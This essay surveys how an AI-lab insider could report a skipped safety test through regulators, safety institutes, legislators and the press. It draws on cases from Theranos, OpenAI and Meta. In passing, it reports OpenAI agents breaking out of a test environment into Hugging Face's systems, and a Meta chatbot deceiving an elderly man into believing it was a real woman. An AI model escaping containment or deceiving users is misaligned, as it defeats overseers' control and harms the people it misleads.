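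New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows, but they define "incident" in essentially the same narrow way as California. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and its Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For whistleblowers, New York relies on its general labour law instead of a dedicated chapter like California's. The general law is more generous in one respect, because it lets employees and contractors report their employer's conduct to a public body even if the conduct is legal, provided they reasonably believe that it poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

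SB 53's fines are small for the companies that bear most of its duties. Those companies have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of what they take in each year. A company might well pay that to keep a launch date, but it would be less willing to have a court find that it lied about safety.

### Using consumer and securities law

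The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI statute to enforce, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2026 it used that power to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. An agency spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The demands covered security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the investigation cited in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026).

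If a company tells customers in its marketing materials that it tests its models thoroughly, and internal records show that it doesn't, the FTC can treat the claim as deception without showing that the model is dangerous. Less than two weeks after sending the subpoenas, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

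This suits the tester's evidence unusually well, because she has a public promise and an internal message contradicting it. Investigators who send a 50-page demand may receive a huge number of documents, and she could tell them which message to look for. The FTC can also go to court when it believes a company is about to break the law, so it doesn't have to wait for the launch.

However, consumer law has a serious weakness: it prohibits false promises about testing but doesn't prohibit releasing an untested product. The company could announce that it no longer intends to finish the biological test and then launch on schedule. In California, it could similarly revise its safety framework and publish its reasons. The tester would have forced the company to tell customers the truth, but she would not get her ten weeks. She would have succeeded if her aim was to inform people, but not if it was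 to avert the harm.

The FTC is also less suited to reports from insiders. It takes complaints through general public forms, and the FTC Act doesn't protect the people who make them from retaliation. In California, SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a federal authority, but someone in a state with weaker labour law might have no protection.

The SEC offers insiders much more. Its whistleblower programme accepts tips online and lets people stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for them. If the information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the insider can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Federal law forbids retaliation against people who report to the SEC. The SEC's rules also forbid companies to obstruct such reports, which is why insiders complained to it in 2024 about OpenAI's exit agreements.

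But the SEC protects investors, so the tester would have to argue that the company misled them about something that mattered to their decisions. An unfinished safety test might qualify if the company had told investors that it completes such tests, or if a failure could cost it a great deal of money. The rules against fraud apply to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones, but they are easier to use once a company goes public, because it then has to publish detailed statements about its risks. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026. An American insider doesn't automatically lose her SEC protection if she tips off the EU AI Office, but AIWI warns that she must follow a separate procedure to get that protection and should see a lawyer before reporting.

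### Safety institutes

The tester's problem is technical, so she may prefer to talk to people who understand it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. Both test advanced models, usually under agreements with the developers. In November 2024, under their earlier names, they published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including its biological capabilities. Their staff could read the tester's logs and tell her whether the missing runs matter.

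Neither institute appears to run an intake for insiders like the one in Brussels, which AIWI described in November 2025 as the world's first whistleblowing channel to specialise in AI. The nearest American equivalent is a set of channels that federal agencies created in October 2026 for sharing information about incidents and near-misses with CAISI's parent institute and two security agencies. Hoefer explains that these channels accompany voluntary guidance for developers. The guidance covers agents that defeat their operators' controls by taking significant actions nobody instructed, and near-misses that could foreseeably have led to such an event, so it does not cover a cancelled test. The White House has separately told companies that they must report incidents immediately, but its announcement named no penalties for those that don't (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident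 reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

An insider can write to an institute without a special form, but the law may not protect her. California's SB 53 protects some disclosures to a "federal authority". That plausibly includes CAISI, though no court seems to have decided whether the phrase covers an agency with no regulatory powers. In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, even if no law has been broken. They qualify most easily when they report to their employer or to a body on an official list of "prescribed persons". The AI Security Institute was not on the list in 2025, so a worker who wrote to it would probably have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to wider disclosures, including those to journalists.

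If the institute already had access to the model, its staff could respond to her report by running their own biological tests, perhaps before the launch. They could also ask the company about its testing as part of their normal work together, without mentioning that anyone had complained. If the results were alarming, they could warn the company and brief ministers or officials, but they could not order the company to delay the launch.

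Even this is difficult because institutes depend on voluntary access. Developers may share less if they suspect that institute staff encourage leaks, and an institute can't do much of its work without them. Its managers therefore have a reason to handle an insider's report gently or send her to somebody else. Developers can also be slow to cooperate. The Next Web reports that EU officials spent months asking Anthropic to let them examine its Mythos model, and that the company agreed only in June 2026. The AI Office did not yet have the power to require access at that point.

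One could conclude that governments should give the institutes legal powers. The usual objection is that companies speak frankly to institute staff because the staff can't punish them, and that companies would bring lawyers to every meeting if the staff could. This objection has some merit, since much useful safety information is hard to demand in writing. But frankness has not helped in the tester's case, where the company has made its decision and told nobody outside. An institute that can't compel disclosure will learn about the cancelled test only if the company or an insider mentions it.

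The institute's main value to her may be its opinion. If its staff tell her that the completed half of the test already covers the most worrying capabilities, she might decide that telling anyone else isn't justified. If they say it doesn't, a regulator will find her report much harder to dismiss. CAISI is also part of the department that in June ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, so a warning from its experts could reach officials who are willing to act. She doesn't have to publish the logs to get either benefit.

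### Theranos and the laboratory certificate

A complaint can work very well when it reaches an agency with expertise and power. Erika Cheung joined Theranos in 2013, a California blood-testing company that said its machines could run many tests on a few drops of blood. While working in the laboratory, she saw the machines repeatedly fail quality checks. She raised the problem inside the company and resigned after about six months.

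In 2014 Tyler Shultz, a Theranos employee, used a false name to ask New York's health department about how the company checked the accuracy of its tests. An official replied that the practice he described would amount to cheating. No public action followed, and Theranos went on testing patients' blood.

In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that certifies American laboratories. Its inspectors arrived at the Theranos laboratory in Newark, California, within days. In January 2016 the agency told the company that its failings put patients in immediate jeopardy. That July it revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

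John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* had been investigating Theranos since early 2015, and Cheung was one of his sources. He published his first article in October, after the inspection had begun, so it did not cause the inspection. His articles probably made it harder for the company to play down what the inspectors found, and their findings supported his reporting. It is impossible to say how far the agency would have gone without the press coverage.

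Cheung had several advantages that the tester lacks. Laboratories must meet detailed quality standards, so officials did not have to invent a legal basis for acting. The inspectors knew how to read quality-control records and could find them on the premises. She didn't have to prove that a wrong result had hurt anybody. Above all, the laboratory could not lawfully test patients without its certificate.

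Even so, about ten months passed between her complaint and the revocation. An agency with the same powers, working at the same pace, would not have finished the tester's case before her company's launch. It would have needed an emergency power, or a rule like the one Kelsey used with thalidomide, which would have kept the model off the market while officials investigated.

### OpenAI's restructuring and charity law

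State attorneys general had a different kind of power over OpenAI, because they supervise charities and can go to court if one misuses its assets. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and its nonprofit board later controlled a growing business. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring under which the nonprofit would give up that control. California's attorney general had authority because OpenAI operated there, and Delaware's because it was incorporated there.

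In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton published an open letter to both attorneys general. They argued that the nonprofit's control was a safeguard OpenAI had promised the public, and that the nonprofit could not properly sell that control. They asked the attorneys general to demand answers and stop the plan.

In May, OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead in October 2025, with conditions. The business's directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general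 secured this power for the committee in their role as charity supervisors, although no AI statute in the United States gave any official the same power over OpenAI.

The former employees weren't solely responsible for the result. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the same plan, a coalition of California charities had petitioned the state, and Delaware's Attorney General was already reviewing the plan. The result is also limited because the committee belongs to OpenAI. Its members may never use their power, and outsiders may never learn that they considered it.

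Still, the appeal went to officials whose cooperation OpenAI badly needed at the time. Some investors had made part of their funding depend on the restructuring, so delay was expensive. The former employees also took little risk with confidential material, because they relied largely on OpenAI's public commitments and on their own credibility as people who had worked under those commitments.

An insider at another company should therefore ask whether the company currently needs official approval for anything. A merger may need clearance from competition authorities, and a sale to the government has to satisfy a procurement office. These officials may not be interested in model safety as such, but some can ask about it before they approve, which is usually when they have the most leverage. The former OpenAI employees had to act while the restructuring was still pending, whereas Cheung could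 complain to the laboratory agency at any time because Theranos needed its certificate every day.

### Do whistleblowers change what regulators do?

The best statistical evidence on how insiders usually affect enforcement comes from financial fraud. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde examined more than 600 cases in which American authorities had acted against companies for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2012. They used government records of employees' allegations to identify whistleblowers in about a fifth of the cases, then compared penalties in cases with and without a whistleblower, adjusting for differences between the companies and the violations.

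When a whistleblower was involved, penalties were roughly $90 million higher for companies and more than $50 million higher for the employees responsible. Prison sentences for executives were about two years longer, and regulators began enforcement proceedings sooner. An insider can tell investigators where to look and who knew what, which plausibly helps them build a stronger case in less time.

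Whistleblowers may not have caused the whole difference the study found. Employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which attract the largest penalties anyway. The four researchers could adjust for a fraud's size where they could measure it, but not for everything an employee might notice, such as how brazenly her managers lied.

A bigger problem for anyone deciding whether to report is that every case in the sample ended in enforcement. The study can show that insiders are associated with tougher outcomes once the authorities have acted, but not how likely a report is to make them act. The comparison leaves out the thousands of tips that lead to nothing. An AI insider most needs to know about those cases, because the authorities may decide they lack jurisdiction over what she reports.

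Financial regulators also have advantages that AI regulators don't. The law on false accounts is old and detailed, investigators know how to read a ledger, and a court can estimate what shareholders lost. There is no comparable way to estimate the harm from an unfinished biological test. The finding probably applies best to complaints to the SEC or the FTC, where the tester would also be alleging a false statement, and least well to complaints that a model is dangerous but legal.

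Penalties are an imperfect measure of success. A fine two years after the launch would not undo any harm the model had already contributed to, but it might influence what the company does next. In a separate 2017 study, Wilde found that companies facing whistleblowing allegations were less likely to misreport their finances in the following years than similar companies without such allegations. If AI developers respond the same way, a report that comes too late for this model could still lead the company to test the next one properly.

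## Testifying to or briefing legislators

The officials in the previous section can only use powers that a statute gives them. If no statute lets anyone delay the launch of an undertested model, only legislators can write one. That takes far longer than eight weeks, but in the meantime they can ask the company awkward questions, and a chief executive will find a senator harder to ignore than an employee.

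### Four ways to tell a legislator

The least public option is a private briefing, in which the tester phones the office of a senator who works on AI, or the staff of a committee, and talks to an aide for an hour. Nobody makes a transcript, and the aide decides what to pass on. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so her company can't get the aide's notes through a records request. Her confidentiality otherwise depends on the aide's discretion, so she should agree at the start what the office may repeat and to whom. Groups of legislators also hold closed briefings. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for one in September 2026, at which senators of both parties would hear from Geoffrey Hinton and two other experts.

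A letter to a member gives the office something firmer to act on, but once the tester sends it, the member can forward it to an agency, show it to the company or publish it without asking her.

A witness who volunteers to testify at a public hearing writes her own opening statement, which the committee publishes. She then has to answer whatever the members ask, on camera. American courts generally don't allow defamation suits over relevant testimony to a legislative committee. But the company could still argue that she chose to break her confidentiality agreement, since she volunteered to testify.

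A subpoena weakens that argument because it legally compels her to appear, so some willing witnesses ask a committee for one. But she can then no longer choose what to withhold, since refusing to answer can be a crime unless she invokes her right not to incriminate herself. The committee decides whether to question her in public or in private.

She could still lose her job. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who tell a member or committee of Congress about suspected fraud on shareholders. California's general whistleblower statute covers testimony to a public body holding a hearing, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe her testimony reveals a violation of the law. New York's broader labour law counts Congress, its members and their staff as public bodies, so it could protect even the phone call to the aide. In Britain, MPs are on the official list of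 prescribed persons that omitted the AI Security Institute, but only for matters that other bodies on the list handle.

### The legislator's immunity

Members of Congress have much stronger legal protection than the people who inform them. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone from suing or prosecuting them for what they say in congressional proceedings. The leading case on the clause's scope is *Gravel v. United States* (1972), which arose from the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War.

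Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study, copied it and first took it to senators, including J. William Fulbright, who did not publish it. Newspapers began printing extracts in June 1971, and the government went to court to stop them. On the night of 29 June, Senator Mike Gravel convened his subcommittee on public buildings, read aloud from the study and placed all 47 volumes in the public record.

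A grand jury investigating the leak then summoned one of Gravel's aides. The Supreme Court ruled that the immunity covered the aide for any work that it would have covered if Gravel had done it himself. Prosecutors could not question either man about what happened at the hearing. The immunity did not cover Gravel's later arrangement with a private publisher to release the papers as a book. The majority also allowed questions about preparations for the hearing if those questions were relevant to a crime by somebody else, and a dissenting justice warned that this could force members to reveal their sources. Ellsberg had no immunity, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. The judge dismissed the charges during his 1973 trial because of the government's misconduct.

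If the tester gives a senator the message cancelling the biological runs, he can read it out in a hearing and the company can't sue him for it, though it can still dismiss or sue her. He could also read out the test logs, and she would have no legal way to stop him, so she has good reason not to give him those.

### From a conversation to a law

Suppose the tester briefs the senator's aide at the start of the first week. If the aide takes her seriously, the senator might write to the chief executive by the end of week two and ask for answers by the end of week four. The company has no duty to reply to a single senator, but its lawyers will be nervous about putting anything in writing that an internal message might contradict. The four weeks left before the launch would be enough time to change a decision, but the company would have to delay the launch to finish ten weeks of tests.

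Legislators usually send letters, even when they have stronger tools. The House Oversight Committee's *Activities of the Committee on Oversight and Accountability* (2025) records nearly 700 investigative letters and a little over 50 subpoenas over two years. Members of the minority party usually can't issue subpoenas. When twenty House Democrats wanted OpenAI to protect its whistleblowers and keep a pause on its models until independent oversight existed, they could only ask its chief executive, Sam Altman, by letter, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

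A hearing might follow in weeks four to eight if a committee chair wants one. Committees normally have to announce a hearing a week ahead, and finding a date and witnesses takes longer than that. If the company withholds its test records, the committee can subpoena them, but companies tend to negotiate over what they provide, and a court fight could continue for months after the launch. The senator might get a faster response by asking the Federal Trade Commission to look into the broken promise. The agency can investigate immediately, and its officials have reason to listen to senators, who help set their budget.

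Legislators can move fast when an event frightens them. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 23 July there was a House bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Five days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, reported that Altman was due to meet Senator Mark Warner that week. A Senate investigation of OpenAI was under way by 10 September, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). Even after such a public failure, the investigation was only getting started around the time the tester's model would go on sale.

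Passing a law takes much longer. In early 2020 the Senate Finance Committee began investigating the United Network for Organ Sharing, a private nonprofit that ran the American transplant system under a federal contract. The committee subpoenaed documents in 2021 and held a hearing in 2022. According to the Niskanen Center's *Investigating the Investigators*, the senators found that bad management had led to usable organs being discarded, and then promoted a law to open the contract to competitors, which the president signed in 2023. The investigation worked, but it took more than three years, and its target depended on a government contract.

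### What insiders told the Senate in 2024

On 17 September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives". Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) lists four witnesses: Helen Toner, William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris. Toner had sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and left after he returned. She told the senators that people outside the leading companies underestimate how seriously those inside take the goal of building machines as capable as humans. She asked for transparency requirements, independent audits, better ways to test AI, more technical expertise in government, clearer liability and stronger whistleblower protection.

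Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, made the most specific allegations. *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (Broadband Breakfast, 2024) quotes him as saying that security "was not prioritized" while he was there. For long periods, he said, weaknesses in the company's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he also warned that OpenAI's newest system had taken a step towards helping with biological weapons, and that the company had repeatedly put release ahead of rigorous testing, which is close to the tester's own complaint. He wanted independent testing before and after release, an oversight body outside the companies, and a safe way for employees to reach the government.

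Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, urged closer study of what goes into AI systems and what comes out. Harris, who had worked at Meta, complained that companies call for regulation while their lobbyists try to kill or weaken every AI bill, according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*.

The testimony probably gave sympathetic senators better evidence for things they already wanted to do, but it is hard to show that much else came of the hearing. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and five of its six original sponsors sat on the Judiciary Committee. The bill would protect people who report security lapses that could let somebody steal AI technology, such as those Saunders had described. But Grassley had written to OpenAI about its exit agreements before the hearing, according to a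 release from his office, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the hearing, proposed a bill to make developers put advanced models through a government testing programme before release. They had published a plan for licensing AI developers two years earlier, so they already supported regulation when they heard the witnesses.

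None of these proposals had become law two years later, when Hawley chaired another hearing with another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that he had resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He estimated about a 50% chance that AI would be doing the whole AI research process by the end of 2028.

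### The letter for SB 1047

In the same month as the first Senate hearing, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a letter asking California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, which the legislature had just passed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess whether they could cause catastrophic harm, to build in a way to shut them down, and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The signatories used their standing as people who build these systems to say that the testing was feasible, and they revealed no secrets.

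Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, less than three weeks after the letter. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, so it would miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, the transparency law that gives California's Attorney General some power over large developers.

Other explanations for SB 53's passage are at least as good as the employees' letter. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills and might well have tried again without the letter. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 also required much less of the companies than the vetoed bill, and Anthropic endorsed it.

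What happened to the employees' main request is another reason to doubt that they won. Under SB 1047, the tester could have argued that her company was failing a legal duty to assess its model. SB 53 lets companies design their own frameworks, so she has to show that her company broke a promise it chose to make. The whistleblower provisions survived in a different form. Former employees had by then complained publicly about pressure to stay silent, which may have helped by showing legislators who the provisions were for.

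### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley's bill would fill some gaps in insiders' legal protection. It would forbid retaliation against people who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also cover reports inside the company to a supervisor or someone with power to investigate. The bill does not list journalists or the public as protected recipients.

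*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest proposal so far, mainly because employees would not have to allege that anyone had broken the law. They could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal law has used that standard for decades to protect government employees, and it is looser than California's threshold for catastrophic risk. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that they were right, and the company could not enforce an earlier agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration.

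The company would still argue that an unfinished test is not a specific danger. The tester could reply that skipping a test for a named catastrophic use is specific enough, but no court has considered the point.

The Senate sent the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions in May 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page, showed no further action by June 2026. Only one of the committee's 23 members had sponsored it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 organisations urging the health committee's chairman to take up the bill.

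Grassley and Senator Chris Coons therefore filed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The amendment would also protect contractors. By mid-October the defence bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Negotiators could still leave the amendment out of the final text. If they do, the original bill will almost certainly lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

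Another bill would protect insiders who report to the Federal Trade Commission, since the agency's own statute currently gives them no protection. Jan Schakowsky's office announced it in October 2026, five years after Frances Haugen told the Senate about harms at Facebook (*Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

### Do hearings change what organisations do?

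The best evidence that hearings matter concerns oversight of government agencies. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein (2018) collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies' conduct ("infractions") from inspectors' reports, official lists of management problems and newspaper editorials between 1991 and 2012. He checked whether Congress held a hearing on the same agency and subject within a year, and whether the criticism came up again in the year after that.

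Feinstein paired each infraction that got a hearing with a similar one that didn't, because Congress might pick problems that are unusually easy or hard to fix, which would skew a simple comparison. Both infractions in a pair had to concern the same subject in the same two-year Congress, and he matched them as closely as he could on press attention, agency type and the political distance between the agency and its overseers.

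Problems recurred 33.3% of the time after a hearing and 40.9% of the time without one. That is a relative fall of 18.5%, or roughly one recurrence prevented for every thirteen problems that got a hearing. For the most politically charged problems, the estimated fall was 14.6% but not statistically significant.

Matching can't remove every difference. Feinstein acknowledges that he could not measure whether a problem was a legislator's pet cause or mattered to a big donor. His outcome measure was whether critics mentioned the problem again, which is not quite the same as whether the agency fixed it.

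Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, used a harder measure, the share of an agency's payments that were for the wrong amount or should not have been made. Both parties want this share to fall, so hearings ought to work well here. After an agency's officials testified, its share fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and the share for individual programmes fell by nearly 0.2 points. The average across programmes was 5.9% in 2021, higher than in 2005 despite dozens of hearings. One alternative statistical method showed no substantial effect. Together, the two studies suggest that hearings help a little, and that they help more with some kinds of problem than others.

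An AI company may respond to a hearing even less than an agency does. Congress created the agencies, funds them and can rewrite their duties, and Feinstein presumes that hearings get much of their force from the threat of legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* defines oversight as the supervision of federal agencies, programmes and policies. Committees can also summon private companies to help find out what laws are needed, but a chief executive who expects no law to pass has less to fear from them. However, a bad hearing can drive away a company's customers and investors, which an agency doesn't have. No comparable study seems to have measured how much hearings change companies' behaviour.

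### New powers or only attention

The argument for going to legislators is that they can change the law, while every other channel has to work with it as it stands. A newspaper can embarrass a company and a regulator can fine it for a false statement, but neither can create a duty to finish safety tests. Legislators have created new duties quickly before. In 2000, Americans learned that failing Firestone tyres had killed more than a hundred people, and Congress passed a law the same year requiring manufacturers to report accident claims to the road safety agency. When the agency was slow to build the reporting system, a House subcommittee criticised it at a hearing in 2002, and the first phase was ready nine months later. But Feinstein notes that legislators at the same hearing also complained about a late rule on tyre pressure warnings, which was still unfinished more than two years afterwards.

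Sceptics can point out that Congress acted on tyres after the deaths, whereas AI insiders want it to act before anyone dies. The 2024 hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to an announcement from Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. By September 2026 members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The Senate's talks on a power to block unsafe models have since stalled. A hearing can even make action less likely if members feel they have dealt with a subject by discussing it.

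I think the sceptics are right about general warnings. Senators have now heard several former employees say that the companies are moving too fast, and one more is unlikely to change a vote. Legislation seems to have stalled because of disagreement over whether rules would slow American companies down, and testimony about danger doesn't settle that.

The tester's evidence is different because it concerns something legislators can't find out for themselves. Many of them have been willing to rely on companies' voluntary promises, and she can show them a company breaking one to keep a launch date, which bears directly on whether promises are enough. The evidence would be more useful to them while they are drafting or negotiating a bill than at a hearing when no bill is being considered, and it would still be useful after the model she tested had gone on sale. She could also give it to an aide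 in private, and the senator could then question her chief executive about it in public.

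## Disclosing through the press

Legislators often learn from the news what to ask a chief executive. Journalists can't demand records or impose fines, but they can act without a statute or a committee's consent. Many reports to officials stall because the danger they describe is legal, but journalists can still cover it. An insider who goes to the press, however, gives up most of her say over what happens to her information.

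### What a journalist does with a disclosure

If the tester gives a reporter the promise and the message cancelling the biological runs, he has to check whether the message is genuine, perhaps by finding a second employee who saw it. He will also press her on what she can't prove. According to the court opinion in *Tides v. The Boeing Co* (Silverman, 2011), the Seattle reporter Andrea James asked a Boeing auditor in 2007 whether he knew of serious deficiencies that had gone unreported, or of auditors whom managers had told to change their findings. He said he knew of no specific cases. The tester would similarly have to admit that she doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, which would make the story duller but harder for the company to refute.

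The reporter then decides how much readers need to see. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained a rulebook of more than 200 pages from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and quoted a small part of it. He included the rulebook's caveat that an "acceptable" chatbot reply was not necessarily an ideal one, which someone posting the worst lines online might have left out.

Before publishing, reporters normally ask the company for comment. Its reply can correct mistakes and may confirm whether a document is real, as Meta's did. But managers also learn from the request that somebody has talked, days before the article appears. The tester should have her dated copy of the promise before the reporter makes the request, because the company could take the original down.

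A source can't control what a story emphasizes. The Boeing auditors had complained to their managers mainly about outside contractors, who helped both design and audit the company's internal controls. But James's newspaper ran the story under the headline "Computer security faults put Boeing at risk", and the court's summary of the article doesn't mention the contractors.

She can't control the timing either. Horwitz, who had earlier broken the *Wall Street Journal*'s Facebook series, said in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) that his work on chatbots and children had spanned two employers. A source who spoke to him early on could not have known when the story would run or which organisation would publish it. An insider with eight weeks until launch needs to tell the reporter the date at the start and ask whether he can publish by then.

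### Reuters and Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta's staff and contractors used the rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", to decide which chatbot replies were acceptable when they trained its AI products. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which reprints the prize-winning articles, quotes a rule that allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could also help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or tell somebody with advanced colon cancer that doctors usually treat it with quartz crystals. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

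Events then moved quickly:

- **Early August 2025.** Reuters sent Meta questions. Meta deleted the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children.
- **14 August.** Reuters published one article about the rules and another about a cognitively impaired man of 76. He had suffered a fatal fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman.
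- **15 August.** Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) demanded every version of the rulebook by 19 September, along with records of who had approved and changed it. Brazilian authorities gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, PPC Land reported.
- **18 August.** The Texas attorney general announced an investigation of Meta and another chatbot company, Character.AI, over privacy and misleading mental health services for children.
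- **25 August.** Forty-four attorneys general wrote to Meta and twelve other AI companies. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) presents the letter as a response to the Meta revelations. It proposed no specific enforcement action, as the National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged.
- **29 August.** Meta said it was training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, and was temporarily limiting which AI characters they could use (Singh, 2025, *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report*).
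- **11 September.** The FTC ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots' effects on children. It used a power meant for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose.
- **17 October.** Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off teenagers' private chats with AI characters from early 2026, according to Fortune (2025).
- **23 January 2026.** Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide, as Diallo (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*.

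Only the deletion clearly happened without pressure from officials, and it came before publication. Meta dropped a rule it couldn't defend because it expected an article. Every later change on the list followed other pressure as well as publication. By the time Meta announced its safeguards for teenagers, it was facing a Senate investigation, an inquiry in Texas and a warning from most of the country's attorneys general. By January, a trial was also about to start in New Mexico, and Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) noted that Meta's lawyers had tried to exclude testimony about chatbots from it. The states' large settlement with Meta in August 2026 isn't part of this sequence because it ended an older dispute about teenagers and social media, which *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) dates to 2023.

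The deletion was also narrow. Meta kept the rules that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic roleplay with adults, although the man who died was an adult whom a chatbot had misled. It declined to give Reuters the revised rulebook, so outsiders couldn't check the other rules. Deleting a sentence doesn't by itself change how a chatbot behaves, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, admitted that the company had enforced its existing ban on such conversations with minors inconsistently.

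The articles' influence on officials is easier to trace because some officials gave their reasons. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) cites the Reuters article among its grounds for supporting the FTC study. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) points to remarks she had made in April and June, before Reuters published. She too relied on journalism, including an earlier article by Horwitz, and on reports that employees might have warned their companies about the risk to children. So Reuters strengthened the case for a study that Holyoak already wanted. Senator Ed Markey had asked Meta in September 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots. Two years later, when minors still had access, he repeated the request and could now quote the company's own rules.

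### Cheap changes and expensive ones

Dropping a few indefensible sentences cost Meta almost nothing, but Horwitz's reporting on fraudulent adverts, published that November, concerned far more money. According to an internal document from 2024, the scam adverts carrying the most legal risk brought in an estimated $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. The document also recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was company policy. In December the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scams, citing the Reuters reports.

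If the document is accurate, bad publicity alone was unlikely to make Meta give up that revenue, but a credible threat from a regulator might have done so. The tester also wants something expensive, since a ten-week delay could lose her company customers and let a rival launch first. An article might persuade managers to reword the promise or announce extra monitoring, but it would probably get the missing runs finished only if it led someone with legal power or a major customer to act.

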